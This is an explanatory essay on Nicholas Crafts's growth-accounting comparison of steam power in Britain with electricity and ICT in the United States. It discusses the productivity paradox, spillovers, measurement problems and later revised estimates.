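# Nicholas Crafts's comparison of steam, electricity and ICT, and its use as a benchmark for AI's effect on growth

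## The productivity paradox and how Crafts measured a technology's contribution

In the 1970s and 1980s, American companies invested heavily in computers while productivity grew slowly. Economists call this the productivity paradox. Growth slowed in both labour productivity, which is output per worker or per hour, and total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of capital and labour combined.

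In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2002), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts examined the paradox by comparing information and communications technology (ICT, meaning computer hardware, software and communication equipment) with steam and electricity. He used growth accounting, which splits measured growth into the parts due to capital, labour and a residual, to estimate how much steam had added to growth in Britain and how much electricity and later ICT had added in the United States. Economists now use this comparison as a benchmark for AI's effect on growth.

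### Solow's remark and David's dynamo

The paradox began in July 1987, when Robert Solow, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark was an aside in *We'd Better Watch Out*, his review of a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman for the New York Times Book Review. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing, but they declined to show that it had changed the pattern of productivity growth. Solow called this a cop-out. He suspected that they, like everyone else, were embarrassed that what felt like a technological revolution had coincided with a slowdown in productivity growth, even in Japan.

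US productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that labour productivity grew by 2.9% a year and TFP by 1.9% from 1948 to 1973, but that the rates then fell to 1.1% and 0.2%. Solow did not say which measure he meant, though Triplett thought it must have been TFP.

The best-known historical answer came from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. He argued in *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) that people in 1900 might well have said that electric dynamos were everywhere except in the economic statistics. To get the full benefit of electricity, factory owners had to change the plant itself as well as its power source, and old plants lasted a long time. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), David reported that electric motors supplied roughly 5% of mechanical horsepower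 in American manufacturing in 1899 and 11% in 1904, and passed the halfway mark only in the 1920s. By his reckoning, the American economy of the late 1980s had got about as far with computers as its factories had with electricity at the start of the century, so economists should wait for the productivity gains.

Triplett was not persuaded, because the prices of computing and electricity followed different paths. The price of computing power fell more than two thousandfold in about 45 years, whereas electricity, by David's own account, began to get cheaper only in its fourth decade. Cheap computing replaced desk calculators and punched-card sorters early on. Electricity first made it possible to put factories where there was no river, and it displaced water and steam power only after a long lag. If Triplett is right, the most valuable uses of computers came first and each later use was worth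 less, so there is little reason to expect a delayed surge.

An analogy of this sort can support opposite conclusions, because it concerns the timing of an effect whose size nobody has measured on a common basis. Crafts remarked that although Solow's quip had prompted much research, economists had paid "relatively little attention" to placing ICT in historical perspective, with David the notable exception. He proposed to compare ICT, steam and electricity in one set of accounts.

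Crafts picked steam and electricity because they could similarly be called general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, define these as technologies that many industries use as an input, that have the potential to keep improving, and that make research and development in those industries more productive as they improve. One of their examples is the electric motor, which cut the cost of power and let engineers redesign factories that had been laid out around shafts and belts.

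### The production function and the residual

Growth accounting starts from a production function, a formula linking what an economy produces to what it uses. Crafts took the standard one, known as Cobb-Douglas:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital and $L$ is labour. The exponent $\alpha$ is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and nothing else changes. $A$ is TFP, which covers anything that gets more output from the same capital and labour. No statistical office can observe $A$ directly, so economists work out its growth as a remainder:

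$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \frac{\Delta Y}{Y} - s_K\frac{\Delta K}{K} - s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L}$$

The symbol $\Delta$ means "change in", so $\Delta Y/Y$ is the growth rate of output. The weights $s_K$ and $s_L$ are the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. The remainder is called the Solow residual, after a 1957 paper by the same Robert Solow. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital earns 30% of income. Capital accounts for 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves a residual of 1.1.

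The calculation multiplies by income shares because they stand in for $\alpha$. In a competitive market, a firm keeps buying machines until the last one earns only what it costs, so capital's earnings are a guide to what it adds to output. Crafts (2008), in *Solow and Growth Accounting*, reports that economic historians generally accept the profit share as a proxy for $\alpha$ and expect it to lie between 0.3 and 0.4.

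The income share of a single kind of capital is harder to measure, because no firm reports what its computers earn. Crafts took his ICT figures from two Federal Reserve economists, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who had to estimate it. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), they assume that every type of capital earns the same net return, because otherwise a firm could raise its profits by moving money to the better asset. To that return they add depreciation and the owner's loss as prices fall. For a personal computer in 1997, these came to about 4%, 30% and 34%, a gross return of 68% a year. They multiply the gross return by the value of the stock and divide by total income. A dollar's worth of computers therefore counts for far more in the accounts than a dollar's worth of buildings, which hold their value for decades. Oliner and Sichel admit that the assumption of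 equal returns will not fit every business all of the time.

### Three channels

To isolate a new technology, Crafts split capital into ICT and everything else, split TFP growth in the same way, and added a term for benefits that the buyers of the equipment do not pay for. With his notation slightly simplified, the equation is:

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = s_O\frac{\Delta K_O}{K_O} + s_I\frac{\Delta K_I}{K_I} + s_L\frac{\Delta L}{L} + \gamma\left(\frac{\Delta A}{A}\right)_{I} + \varphi\left(\frac{\Delta A}{A}\right)_{O} + \beta\frac{\Delta K_I}{K_I}$$

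The subscript $I$ marks ICT and $O$ marks the rest of the economy. $K_I$ is the stock of ICT equipment and software in use, and $s_I$ is the share of national income that goes to its owners. $\gamma$ is the output of the industries that make ICT goods as a share of the economy's output, and $\varphi$ is the corresponding share for all other industries. $\beta$ measures how strongly ICT use raises output beyond what the owners of ICT can collect.

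Capital deepening is the term with $s_I$. Firms install more of the new equipment, and their workers produce more with it. This gain comes from having more capital and doesn't require anyone to become better at using it.

The own TFP contribution, the term with $\gamma$, comes from making the equipment more cheaply. Its weight is the industry's share of output, because an efficiency gain in one industry raises national output in proportion to that industry's size. In the table Crafts compiled for 1974–90, TFP in computer manufacturing grows by 11.4% a year and the industry's output share is 1.1%, so the contribution is about 0.13 percentage points a year.

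TFP spillovers, the term with $\beta$, are hard to measure. Crafts derives them by rewriting the production function so that capital has the exponent $\alpha + \beta$, although its owners still earn only $\alpha$. Weighting capital by its earnings therefore leaves the $\beta$ part in the residual, mixed with every other source of TFP growth. Separating it requires evidence from outside the accounts, such as a comparison between industries that adopted the technology heavily and industries that did not. Crafts had a study of that kind for electricity. He found nothing he could use for ICT and made no entry, so his ICT figures count these spillovers as zero although their size is unknown.

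### The ICT capital line for 1974–90

The full tables are available in Crafts's draft of November 2001. Its figures for American ICT capital between 1974 and 1990 look like this, with the contribution of each type worked out by multiplication:

| Type of capital | Growth of the stock (% a year) | Income share (%) | Contribution (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 28.8 | 1.0 | 0.29 |
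| Software | 14.7 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Communication equipment | 7.7 | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| All ICT capital | | 3.3 | 0.52 |

(The rounded entries add to 0.53; the unrounded ones give 0.52.)

Strictly, these are contributions to the growth of output, since Crafts used the growth of the whole stock. Capital deepening is growth in capital per worker or per hour, so calculating it requires subtracting the growth of labour first. With a combined share of 3.3%, each percentage point of growth in hours worked would lower the total by only about 0.03 percentage points.

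The hardware line illustrates Crafts's central argument that a technology's contribution to growth depends on its share of income as well as how fast its stock grows. A stock that grows by 28.8% a year doubles in under three years, yet hardware added less than a third of a percentage point to annual growth because it earned only 1% of national income. At that share, the stock would have to double every year to add one point. Falling prices widen the gap between the stock's growth and its contribution. When computers get cheaper, firms buy many more of them, so the real stock grows rapidly, but each unit is worth less, so the income share rises slowly. Oliner and Sichel calculate that in the early 1990s the hardware stock grew by about 17% a year with an income share of 1.4%, and again contributed around a quarter of a point.

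Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, had already attributed the puzzle to unrealistic expectations. Triplett reports that when they assumed computers earned far more than other capital, the estimated contribution of computing equipment rose from around 0.2 points to 0.3 or 0.4, which is still small. Crafts added that a general-purpose technology normally contributes little in its early decades. Crafts (2010), in *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth*, goes further and calls the contribution of ICT in the late 1980s "already stunning" by earlier standards.

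Computers' small share accounts well for their modest effect on output and labour productivity, but much less well for the behaviour of TFP. Triplett points out that this kind of growth accounting explains why growth was not higher, but not why TFP growth was not higher, since computers that only replace other inputs need not raise TFP. David made a related complaint about Sichel's version of the argument. He said that a small share does not explain why TFP growth collapsed, and that if computers earned only a normal return and brought no wider benefits, the lack of those benefits still needs explaining. Crafts conceded most of this. In his view the paradox was valid only as a question about the apparent absence of TFP spillovers.

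### Gross and net contributions

The 0.52 is also a gross contribution. If a firm spends a million dollars on computers instead of lorries, Crafts's method credits the computers with everything they earn, and the forgone lorries appear only as slightly lower growth in other capital. Crafts warns that the figure can be read as net only if we assume that ICT investment displaced no other investment and that moving resources into the new activity did not reduce TFP growth elsewhere.

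Economic historians also use the social saving, which estimates a technology's net contribution. Robert Fogel developed it in the 1960s to estimate how much poorer the United States would have been without railways. He compared the cost of moving goods by rail with the cost of the next best means. He left railway capital out of the calculation, reasoning that investors could have earned a normal return on something else. Crafts's 2010 paper shows that the social saving is therefore equivalent to the own TFP contribution alone. The choice of method matters a great deal for ICT, because capital makes up about three-quarters of the contribution Crafts measured for 1974–90.

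Crafts chose the gross measure because the existing ICT estimates used it, and he wanted to measure steam and electricity the same way. But the three technologies may have crowded out other investment to different degrees, and the gross measure would overstate the contribution of one that displaced a lot of it.

By this measure, Crafts found that even before the boom of the late 1990s, ICT had added much more to growth than steam had, and at least about as much as electricity had in a similar early phase. He concluded that the true paradox was why economists had expected more from ICT so soon. He called the comparison provisional because the ICT revolution might be far from over and the evidence on spillovers was limited.

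## Steam in Britain, 1760 to 1910

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam made almost no difference to British growth for the next sixty years. In the November 2001 draft of his paper, Crafts estimates that steam contributed 0.008 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1800 and 0.012 between 1800 and 1830. His estimate for 1830 to 1860 is 0.26, including 0.21 from railways.

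Before 1830 the stock of steam engines, which Crafts measured in horsepower, grew by about 5% a year, but engines earned only 0.1% to 0.2% of national income, so this added very little to economic growth. Railways contributed more because Britain built them so quickly. Their capital stock grew by 17.5% a year and earned 0.9% of national income, so it added 0.16 percentage points a year to economic growth. TFP growth in the railways added another 0.05 points.

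Crafts built these figures partly on two older studies. In 1978, G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. In 1970, G. R. Hawke applied Fogel's social-saving method to the railways of England and Wales and estimated a saving of £9.7 million in 1850, when British GDP was £523 million. Crafts (2002) remarked in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that after such modest results, the period's slow TFP growth should have been no great surprise. TFP growth averaged about 0.3% a year between 1780 and 1831.

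### Why steam took so long

Britain had about 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800 and 160,000 in 1830, by J. W. Kanefsky's count, and only then did steam draw level with water power. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives Kanefsky's figures, with a slightly higher one for 1830, and estimates of what a horsepower cost to run:

| Year | Steam horsepower | Water horsepower | Annual cost per steam horsepower (£) |
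|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 8.0 |
| 1907 (cost for 1910) | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 4.0 |

(Costs are in the money of the day and cover coal, labour, interest and depreciation. They are for a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, except in 1760, when the engine is one used in mining.)

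Newcomen engines burned about 30 lb of coal per horsepower per hour. Watt cut this to 12.5 lb, but his engines ran on low-pressure steam, and mill engines improved very little for decades afterwards. As a result, the cost of steam power did not fall between 1800 and 1830. For most users, a water wheel remained cheaper.

Much larger coal savings required high-pressure steam, which needed better boilers. Engineers in Cornwall adopted high pressure early in the nineteenth century because the coal they used to pump out tin mines was very expensive. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and mainly needed reliable engines, so the Cornish design was not profitable for them. High pressure became economic in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Coal use then fell to 5 lb per horsepower-hour by the middle of the century and to 2 lb by the early twentieth.

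High coal use was an even bigger problem for steamships, because they had to carry their own coal. Early steamers burned 10 lb per horsepower per hour, which left too little room for cargo. Even in 1870, after coal use had fallen by three-quarters, a steam voyage of more than about 3,500 miles was unprofitable. By the 1890s, better engines and cheap steel hulls had made the Far East and California viable destinations.

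Steam also remained concentrated in a few industries. In 1870 mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used practically none.

### The estimates to 1910

The 2004 article extends the accounts to 1910 and adds steamships. It also measures capital per worker. The November 2001 draft used growth in the total capital stock but compared the result with growth per person. The change matters little. When Crafts recalculated the draft's table per worker in January 2002, the figure for 1830–60 fell from 0.26 to 0.24.

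Contributions to the growth of British labour productivity, in percentage points a year:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | | | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | | | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Crafts (2003), the working paper of the same title, left out steamships and estimated 0.38 for 1850–70 and 0.21 for 1870–1910. Including ships therefore makes the decline after the peak much gentler but doesn't change when the peak occurs. Crafts puts the lag after Watt's engine at about 80 years in the text of the article and about 100 in the abstract, which roughly correspond to the beginning and end of the peak period.

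By 1850–70 steam capital earned about 3.5% of national income, slightly more than ICT earned in the United States in 1974–90. Yet capital deepening in steam added only 0.20 points a year, compared with 0.41 for ICT in the same article, because steam capital accumulated more slowly. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year and railway capital per worker by 5.9%, far below the rates for computers. Crafts noted that steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

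Growth in Britain's industrial output per worker fell from 1.5% a year in 1831–71 to 0.8% in 1871–1911. Over roughly the same years, the contribution of capital deepening in stationary steam engines to that growth rose from 0.18 percentage points a year to 0.39. These figures also count against a popular explanation of the slowdown, suggested by some theorists of general-purpose technologies, that steam was running out of uses before electricity was ready to replace it.

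### The social-saving calculation

Nobody has the data to calculate TFP growth in steam power as a residual, so Crafts worked it out from the fall in the cost of steam power. If the prices of coal, labour and capital stay the same and a horsepower still gets cheaper, engines must be producing more from the same inputs. The saving to the economy is the fall in cost per horsepower multiplied by the number of horsepower in use.

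For 1870 to 1910 he first converted the costs into 1900 prices, which gives £7.9 per horsepower in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. He then multiplied the difference by the 9.659 million horsepower in Kanefsky's count for 1907. In millions of pounds:

$$(7.9 - 4.0) \times 9.659 = 37.67$$

That was 1.84% of GDP. It took forty years to build up, so it added about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. This is roughly a third of the 0.14 for stationary engines in the table above, and capital deepening accounts for the rest.

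The method is biased in both directions. British firms would not have run nearly ten million horsepower at twice the price, so the saving overstates what cheaper steam was worth to them. But if wages or coal prices rose faster than prices in general, engines must have improved by more than costs fell.

Between 1800 and 1830 the cost of a horsepower stayed at £20.4 while other prices fell, which implies that steam engines were getting worse by 0.6% a year. Crafts thought this unlikely. In the working paper he assumed no change, and added that any rate between −0.6% and 1.2% would not change his main conclusions. In the article he counted only the coal that Cornish engineers had learned to save, worth £84,300 a year by the early 1830s. This saving added about 0.001 percentage points a year to growth between 1800 and 1830.

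### Spillovers

None of these estimates includes TFP spillovers. To set an upper limit on spillovers up to 1860, Crafts credited steam with all the TFP growth that came from cotton, wool and iron, the industries that relied most on it. C. K. Harley had estimated that these industries contributed 0.22 percentage points a year to British TFP growth between 1780 and 1860. Adding this to steam's 0.26 points for 1830–60 gives 0.48, still below the 0.69 Crafts gives for ICT in 1974–90.

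The ceiling is very generous for those three industries, because von Tunzelmann found that inventors developed all the famous eighteenth-century textile machines for other sources of power, and that any important effects of steam on textile technology came only between 1847 and 1860. But the ceiling leaves out every other industry, and it is an eighty-year average applied to the last thirty of those years. To close the gap with ICT, spillovers in 1830–60 would have had to reach 0.43 percentage points a year, about twice what Crafts allowed.

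Crafts took the claim that railways had no spillovers from Hawke, who argued that canals had already determined where British industry would go. *Railways, divergence, and structural change in 19th century England and Wales* (Bogart, You and colleagues, 2022) gives good reason to doubt this, at least for the second half of the century. It compares population growth in more than 9,000 localities. Railway companies preferred places that were going to grow anyway, so the researchers worked out the cheapest routes between large towns and used them to predict which places in between would get a station because of their location rather than their growth prospects. A station by 1851 added 0.87% a year to a locality's population growth over the next forty years and moved men out of farming. Places 3 to 15 km from a station fell behind. The results show that railways concentrated people and work,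 but they do not measure productivity gains.

Crafts expected larger spillovers after 1850. He cited *A General Purpose Technology at Work* (2001), in which Rosenberg and Trajtenberg studied the Corliss engine in the United States. The engine's improved valves saved fuel and delivered power smoothly, which helped manufacturers to build larger works and cluster. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg regard this relocation of economic activity as an important way general-purpose technologies promote long-term growth. The first Corliss engine in Britain dates from 1861. Steamships may have had a similar effect by cutting the cost of trade and letting countries specialise.

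Nobody has measured the spillovers from steam, but it is possible to calculate how large they would have to be for steam to match ICT. Crafts (2004) estimates that ICT contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in 1974–90, which is 0.27 more than steam contributed in 1850–70. British TFP grew by about 0.75% a year between 1831 and 1873, and steam's own TFP contribution in 1850–70 was 0.21 points. Spillovers would therefore have to account for half of the remaining TFP growth. That is a large share, but not an absurd one for the technology that drove the mills, mines and railways. Crafts states in the abstract that measuring spillovers would be unlikely to change his conclusions. In the article itself, he is more guarded about the comparison with ICT, whose spillovers are also unknown.

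Hawke also gave no value to travellers' time. Leunig valued it in *Time is Money* (2006), assuming that third-class passengers would otherwise have walked. In 1865 they paid £4.6 million more in fares than they would have spent on foot, but saved time worth £10.6 million. Across all classes, time savings were equivalent to about 0.07 percentage points a year of extra TFP growth between 1830 and 1865. By 1912 they were worth about 10% of national income, a rise of roughly 0.16 points a year from 1865. Adding these amounts to Crafts's totals still leaves steam's contribution below half a point a year in both of his later periods. Much of the time saved was leisure, which GDP does not count, and a fair comparison would also have to value the unpriced benefits of computers.

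### Horsepower against computer prices

American statisticians measure investment in computers with hedonic price indices, which treat a better machine at the same price as a fall in price. No such indices exist for steam engines. To estimate the effect of this difference, Crafts compared the American figures with those of the United Kingdom, which still used traditional methods. Computer prices fell 7 to 9 percentage points a year faster in the American statistics. He concluded that hedonic indices raise ICT's capital contribution by a little under 0.1 percentage points a year and its own TFP contribution by a similar amount.

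Crafts warned against overstating the point, but it matters for steam's best decades. Removing the adjustment lowers ICT's figure from 0.68 to about 0.5, against 0.41 for steam in 1850–70, which closes two-thirds of the gap. This correction probably lowers ICT's figure too much, because horsepower already measures what an engine can do, and the figures from 1850 use "indicated" horsepower, which reflected real performance better than the old nominal ratings.

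The gap between steam and ICT is also narrow if only the TFP part is counted, as in Fogel's social saving. Steam's figure is then 0.21 for 1850–70, and ICT's is 0.27 for 1974–90. The railway part of steam's figure looks sound, at least for the years after 1870. Crafts, Mills and Mulatu used better data in *Total factor productivity growth on Britain's railways, 1852-1912* and found that railway TFP grew about 1.1% a year, close to the 1.0% in the 2004 article.

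Crafts's claim that steam "always" had a much smaller impact than ICT is therefore weaker for the 1850s and 1860s than it appears from his totals. His finding about the early decades is much more secure, because steam added about 0.02 percentage points a year or less before 1830. Even if that estimate were ten times too low, steam's contribution would still be well below ICT's. His finding that steam's impact peaked late is also secure, because the spillovers missing from the accounts probably came mostly after 1850, and including them would raise the peak without making it earlier.

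## Electricity and ICT in the United States

Electricity spread through American factories much faster than steam had through British ones. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and by 1929 electric motors made up about 78% of the capacity for driving machinery in American manufacturing (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). In the November 2001 draft, Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 points a year in the last ten of those years.

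| Electricity's contribution (percentage points a year) | 1899–1929 | 1919–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of the electric utilities | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| TFP growth in the electric utilities | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| TFP growth in making electrical machinery | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Electrical equipment in use | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| TFP spillover | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.56 | 0.98 |

The spillover accounts for all of the rise in the 1920s. Without it, electricity contributed 0.36 percentage points a year over the full period and 0.28 in the 1920s, when the stock of electrical equipment grew about half as fast. Most of this remaining contribution comes from power stations and transmission lines, which earned 2.4% of national income, compared with 0.6% for the electrical equipment in use.

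Crafts took his estimate of the spillover from a regression in David and Wright's *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics* (1999). TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–29. The regression related each industry's acceleration to how far it had adopted unit drive, in which every machine has its own electric motor. The results implied that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing, or half the increase. Manufacturing made up about 30% of GDP, so Crafts multiplied 2.4 by 0.3 to get 0.7 percentage points for the whole economy. He assumed no spillover in other industries or before 1919, which reduces the average over thirty years to 0.2 percentage points.

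### How unit drive changed the factory

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine usually turned all the machines. Devine describes how the engine drove metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and how leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. Every shaft turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

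The first factory owners to install electric motors kept the shafts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Factories later divided their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and a motor, before moving to unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that the benefits of unit drive went well beyond saving fuel. Walls no longer had to support shafts, so companies could put up lighter, single-storey buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, which moved materials through the plant faster, and could alter one department without shutting down the rest. Factories therefore got more output from their capital. The ratio of capital to output had risen in all seventeen major industry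 groups between 1899 and 1909, but in the 1920s it fell in all but two.

These gains came late because, as David had pointed out, old factories lasted a long time. After about 1914 the real price of electricity fell substantially, and in the 1920s companies invested heavily in new plants.

David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to changes in the labour market as well as to electricity. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to general prices than a decade earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers stayed longer. If the industries that adopted unit drive fastest also changed their hiring and management most, the regression's estimate of electricity's effect would include some of the gains from better use of labour. On the other hand, Crafts's figure leaves out any gains from reorganising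 offices, which nobody had seriously studied.

### ICT before, during and after the boom

Crafts carried his ICT figures on to 2000 with an update by Sichel. The first three rows are again worked out by multiplication.

| ICT's contribution (percentage points a year) | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Software | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Communication equipment | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
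| All ICT capital | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1.36 |
| TFP growth in making computers and semiconductors | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.79 | 1.86 |

(The entries do not always add exactly. For 1991–95 they come to 0.81, but Crafts gives 0.79.)

ICT's contribution to growth more than doubled in the late 1990s. The hardware stock grew by 35.9% a year, twice as fast as in the early 1990s, and hardware and software together earned 4.3% of national income, up from 1.8% in 1974–90. Meanwhile, TFP in semiconductor manufacturing grew by 49.4% a year.

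None of these totals includes spillovers. Crafts cites a study by Kevin Stiroh of the years 1974 to 1991, which found no clear effect of computer investment on TFP growth in the industries that made it. TFP growth outside ICT production contributed 0.51 percentage points a year to growth in 1974–95, but 1.13 in 1996–2000. Crafts thought ICT spillovers might account for a significant part of the increase, partly because companies that reorganised work around computers tended to see productivity gains some years later. But TFP also rises in a boom, when firms use their workers and equipment more fully, and he knew of no estimate that separated the two effects.

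The acceleration lasted about a decade. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimate that ICT added about 0.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in 1974–95, 1.5 in 1995–2004 and 0.6 in 2004–12. Crafts's figure of 1.86 for the late 1990s is therefore from the peak of ICT's contribution.

### The three technologies compared

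Crafts based his ranking on the period before the boom:

| Technology | Period | Contribution (percentage points a year) | Share of growth in GDP per person (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 23.6 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28.2 |
| ICT, United States | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30.4 |

ICT contributed more than two and a half times as many percentage points to growth as steam did. Its lead is much smaller as a share of growth, because the British economy was growing slowly. The figures imply that GDP per person grew by about 1.1% a year in Britain in 1830–60 and by 2.3% in the United States in 1974–90, so steam's small contribution made up nearly a quarter of British growth.

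Percentage points are a better measure for Solow's question than share of growth, because slow growth in the rest of the economy can by itself raise a technology's share. In 1991–95, growth in GDP per person had slowed to about 1.4% a year, so ICT's share jumped from 30.4% to 54.6% even though its contribution rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

The periods also start at different stages of each technology's development. Steam's begins 61 years after Watt's patent, electricity's 17 years after Edison started selling power, and ICT's a little over 20 years after the first commercial computers. At the age electricity had reached in 1899–1929, steam was adding only about 0.01 points a year. The choice of periods therefore favours steam, but ICT's contribution is still much larger.

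Electricity and ICT are closer in age, but the figure for electricity includes its best decade, while the one for ICT stops before its boom. It would be fairer to compare them phase by phase. Crafts's totals imply that electricity added about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth between 1899 and 1919, half of what ICT added in 1974–90. In their boom years, electricity added 0.98 points a year and ICT added 1.86. ICT averaged about 0.93 over the whole of 1974–2000, compared with 0.56 for electricity over thirty years. If David was right that computers in the late 1980s were only at the stage electricity had reached in about 1900, ICT's lead at the same stage was even larger.

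### Measurement problems

In the table above, ICT leads electricity by only 0.13 points, so the ranking is sensitive to how economists measure each technology. The hedonic price indices that raised ICT's figure in the comparison with steam matter more here. Removing their effect lowers ICT's contribution for 1974–90 by about 0.16 points, to 0.53. Crafts accepted that this would leave ICT and electricity about level.

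The choice of ICT estimate matters about as much. Dale Jorgenson and Stiroh estimated that ICT capital contributed 0.32 points a year in 1973–90, while Oliner and Sichel estimated 0.52 for nearly the same years. Jorgenson and Stiroh used a broader definition of national income, which reduced ICT's share by including the services that households get from durable goods such as cars. With their figure, ICT's total would be about 0.5. Crafts had a good reason not to use it, because the income data for earlier periods do not include these services.

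Electricity's figure is also too high. No data existed on the value of electrical capital before 1925, so Crafts applied its 1925 share of the capital stock to the whole period from 1899. Electrical capital was growing quickly, so its share must have been smaller in the middle of the period. If it grew 5 percentage points a year faster than other capital, its share in 1914 would have been a little under 60% of the 1925 figure, and electricity's contribution would fall by about 0.12 points, to 0.44. On this illustrative assumption, the bias would be nearly as large as the one from hedonic prices.

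### The revised estimate of electricity's spillover

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer later made a much larger correction in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (2017), which re-estimated American TFP growth between 1899 and 1941, with separate figures for 38 industries. Earlier work had relied on the 1961 estimates of John Kendrick, who made little allowance for the rapid spread of secondary education. Bakker and colleagues attributed more growth to better-educated workers, which lowered estimated TFP growth from Kendrick's 1.7% a year to 1.3%.

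They then looked for spillovers from electricity in 19 manufacturing industries. For each one they calculated how much TFP growth had accelerated between 1899–1919 and 1919–29, and compared this with the growth of electric motor power per hour worked in the 1920s. The fitted line was:

$$\text{acceleration in TFP growth} = 2.41 + 0.19 \times \text{growth of motor power per hour}$$

For each extra percentage point of annual growth in an industry's motor power per hour, its TFP growth accelerated by an extra 0.19 points on average. But TFP growth would have accelerated by 2.41 points even in an industry where motor power per hour did not grow. Bakker and colleagues calculated a spillover of 0.60 points a year in manufacturing and 0.16 in the private economy as a whole. David and Wright's figure for manufacturing was four times as large.

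These results reduce the spillovers in Crafts's original table from 0.7 to 0.16 for the 1920s and from 0.2 to about 0.05 for 1899–1929. Electricity's total contribution then falls from 0.98 to 0.44 in the 1920s and from 0.56 to 0.41 over the full period. Most of the surge disappears, and electricity's contribution is about the same as steam's in 1850–70, steam's best period. ICT's contribution in 1974–90 is again clearly larger, even after the correction for hedonic prices.

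The new estimate is imprecise because it relies on so few industries. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about twice the central figure, although doubling the spillover would still leave electricity's total for the 1920s at only 0.6. More seriously, the regression can detect only differences between industries. If electricity raised productivity by a similar amount everywhere, the effect would be part of the 2.41. David and Wright found that TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups, which they took as evidence of a common cause. The regression cannot rule this out, but it provides no evidence that the common cause was electricity.

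Bakker and colleagues found no spillover from electric motors in the 1930s. They concluded that such spillovers had not driven American TFP growth, and instead emphasised the country's educated workforce, its research spending and the competition that forced inefficient firms to close. They estimated that electricity's direct effects and spillovers together accounted for 0.23 percentage points of the 1.63% annual TFP growth in the 1920s, or 14%. The abstract of the published version, *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019), is milder about electricity, describing it and the other "great inventions" of the period as important but less dominant than the leading technologies of the British industrial revolution.

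The industry figures also show a much larger own TFP contribution from ICT than from electricity. In the 2017 paper, electric utilities and makers of electrical machinery together contributed about 0.09 percentage points a year between 1899 and 1941. Bakker and colleagues cite Byrne, Oliner and Sichel's estimate that the industries producing ICT contributed 0.43 points a year between 1974 and 2012. Hedonic prices explain some of this difference but are unlikely to explain most of it, because Crafts calculates their effect at roughly 0.1 points.

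### Evidence from other countries

If electricity had large spillovers, other countries that electrified their factories should have benefited too. Ristuccia and Solomou, in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, tested this with data on electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. They found that the strong American relationship between electrification and labour productivity did not generally hold in the other countries. Across 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935, they found at best a moderate correlation.

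This evidence does not fully settle the question, because factories in the other countries used far less electricity. For most of the period, an American manufacturing worker used about three times as much as a European worker, and in the mid-1930s British manufacturers paid about 50% more for it than American ones. Perhaps the gains appear only when electricity is cheap enough for companies to redesign their factories around it. Even so, the American surge of the 1920s is a poor guide to what electricity did elsewhere.

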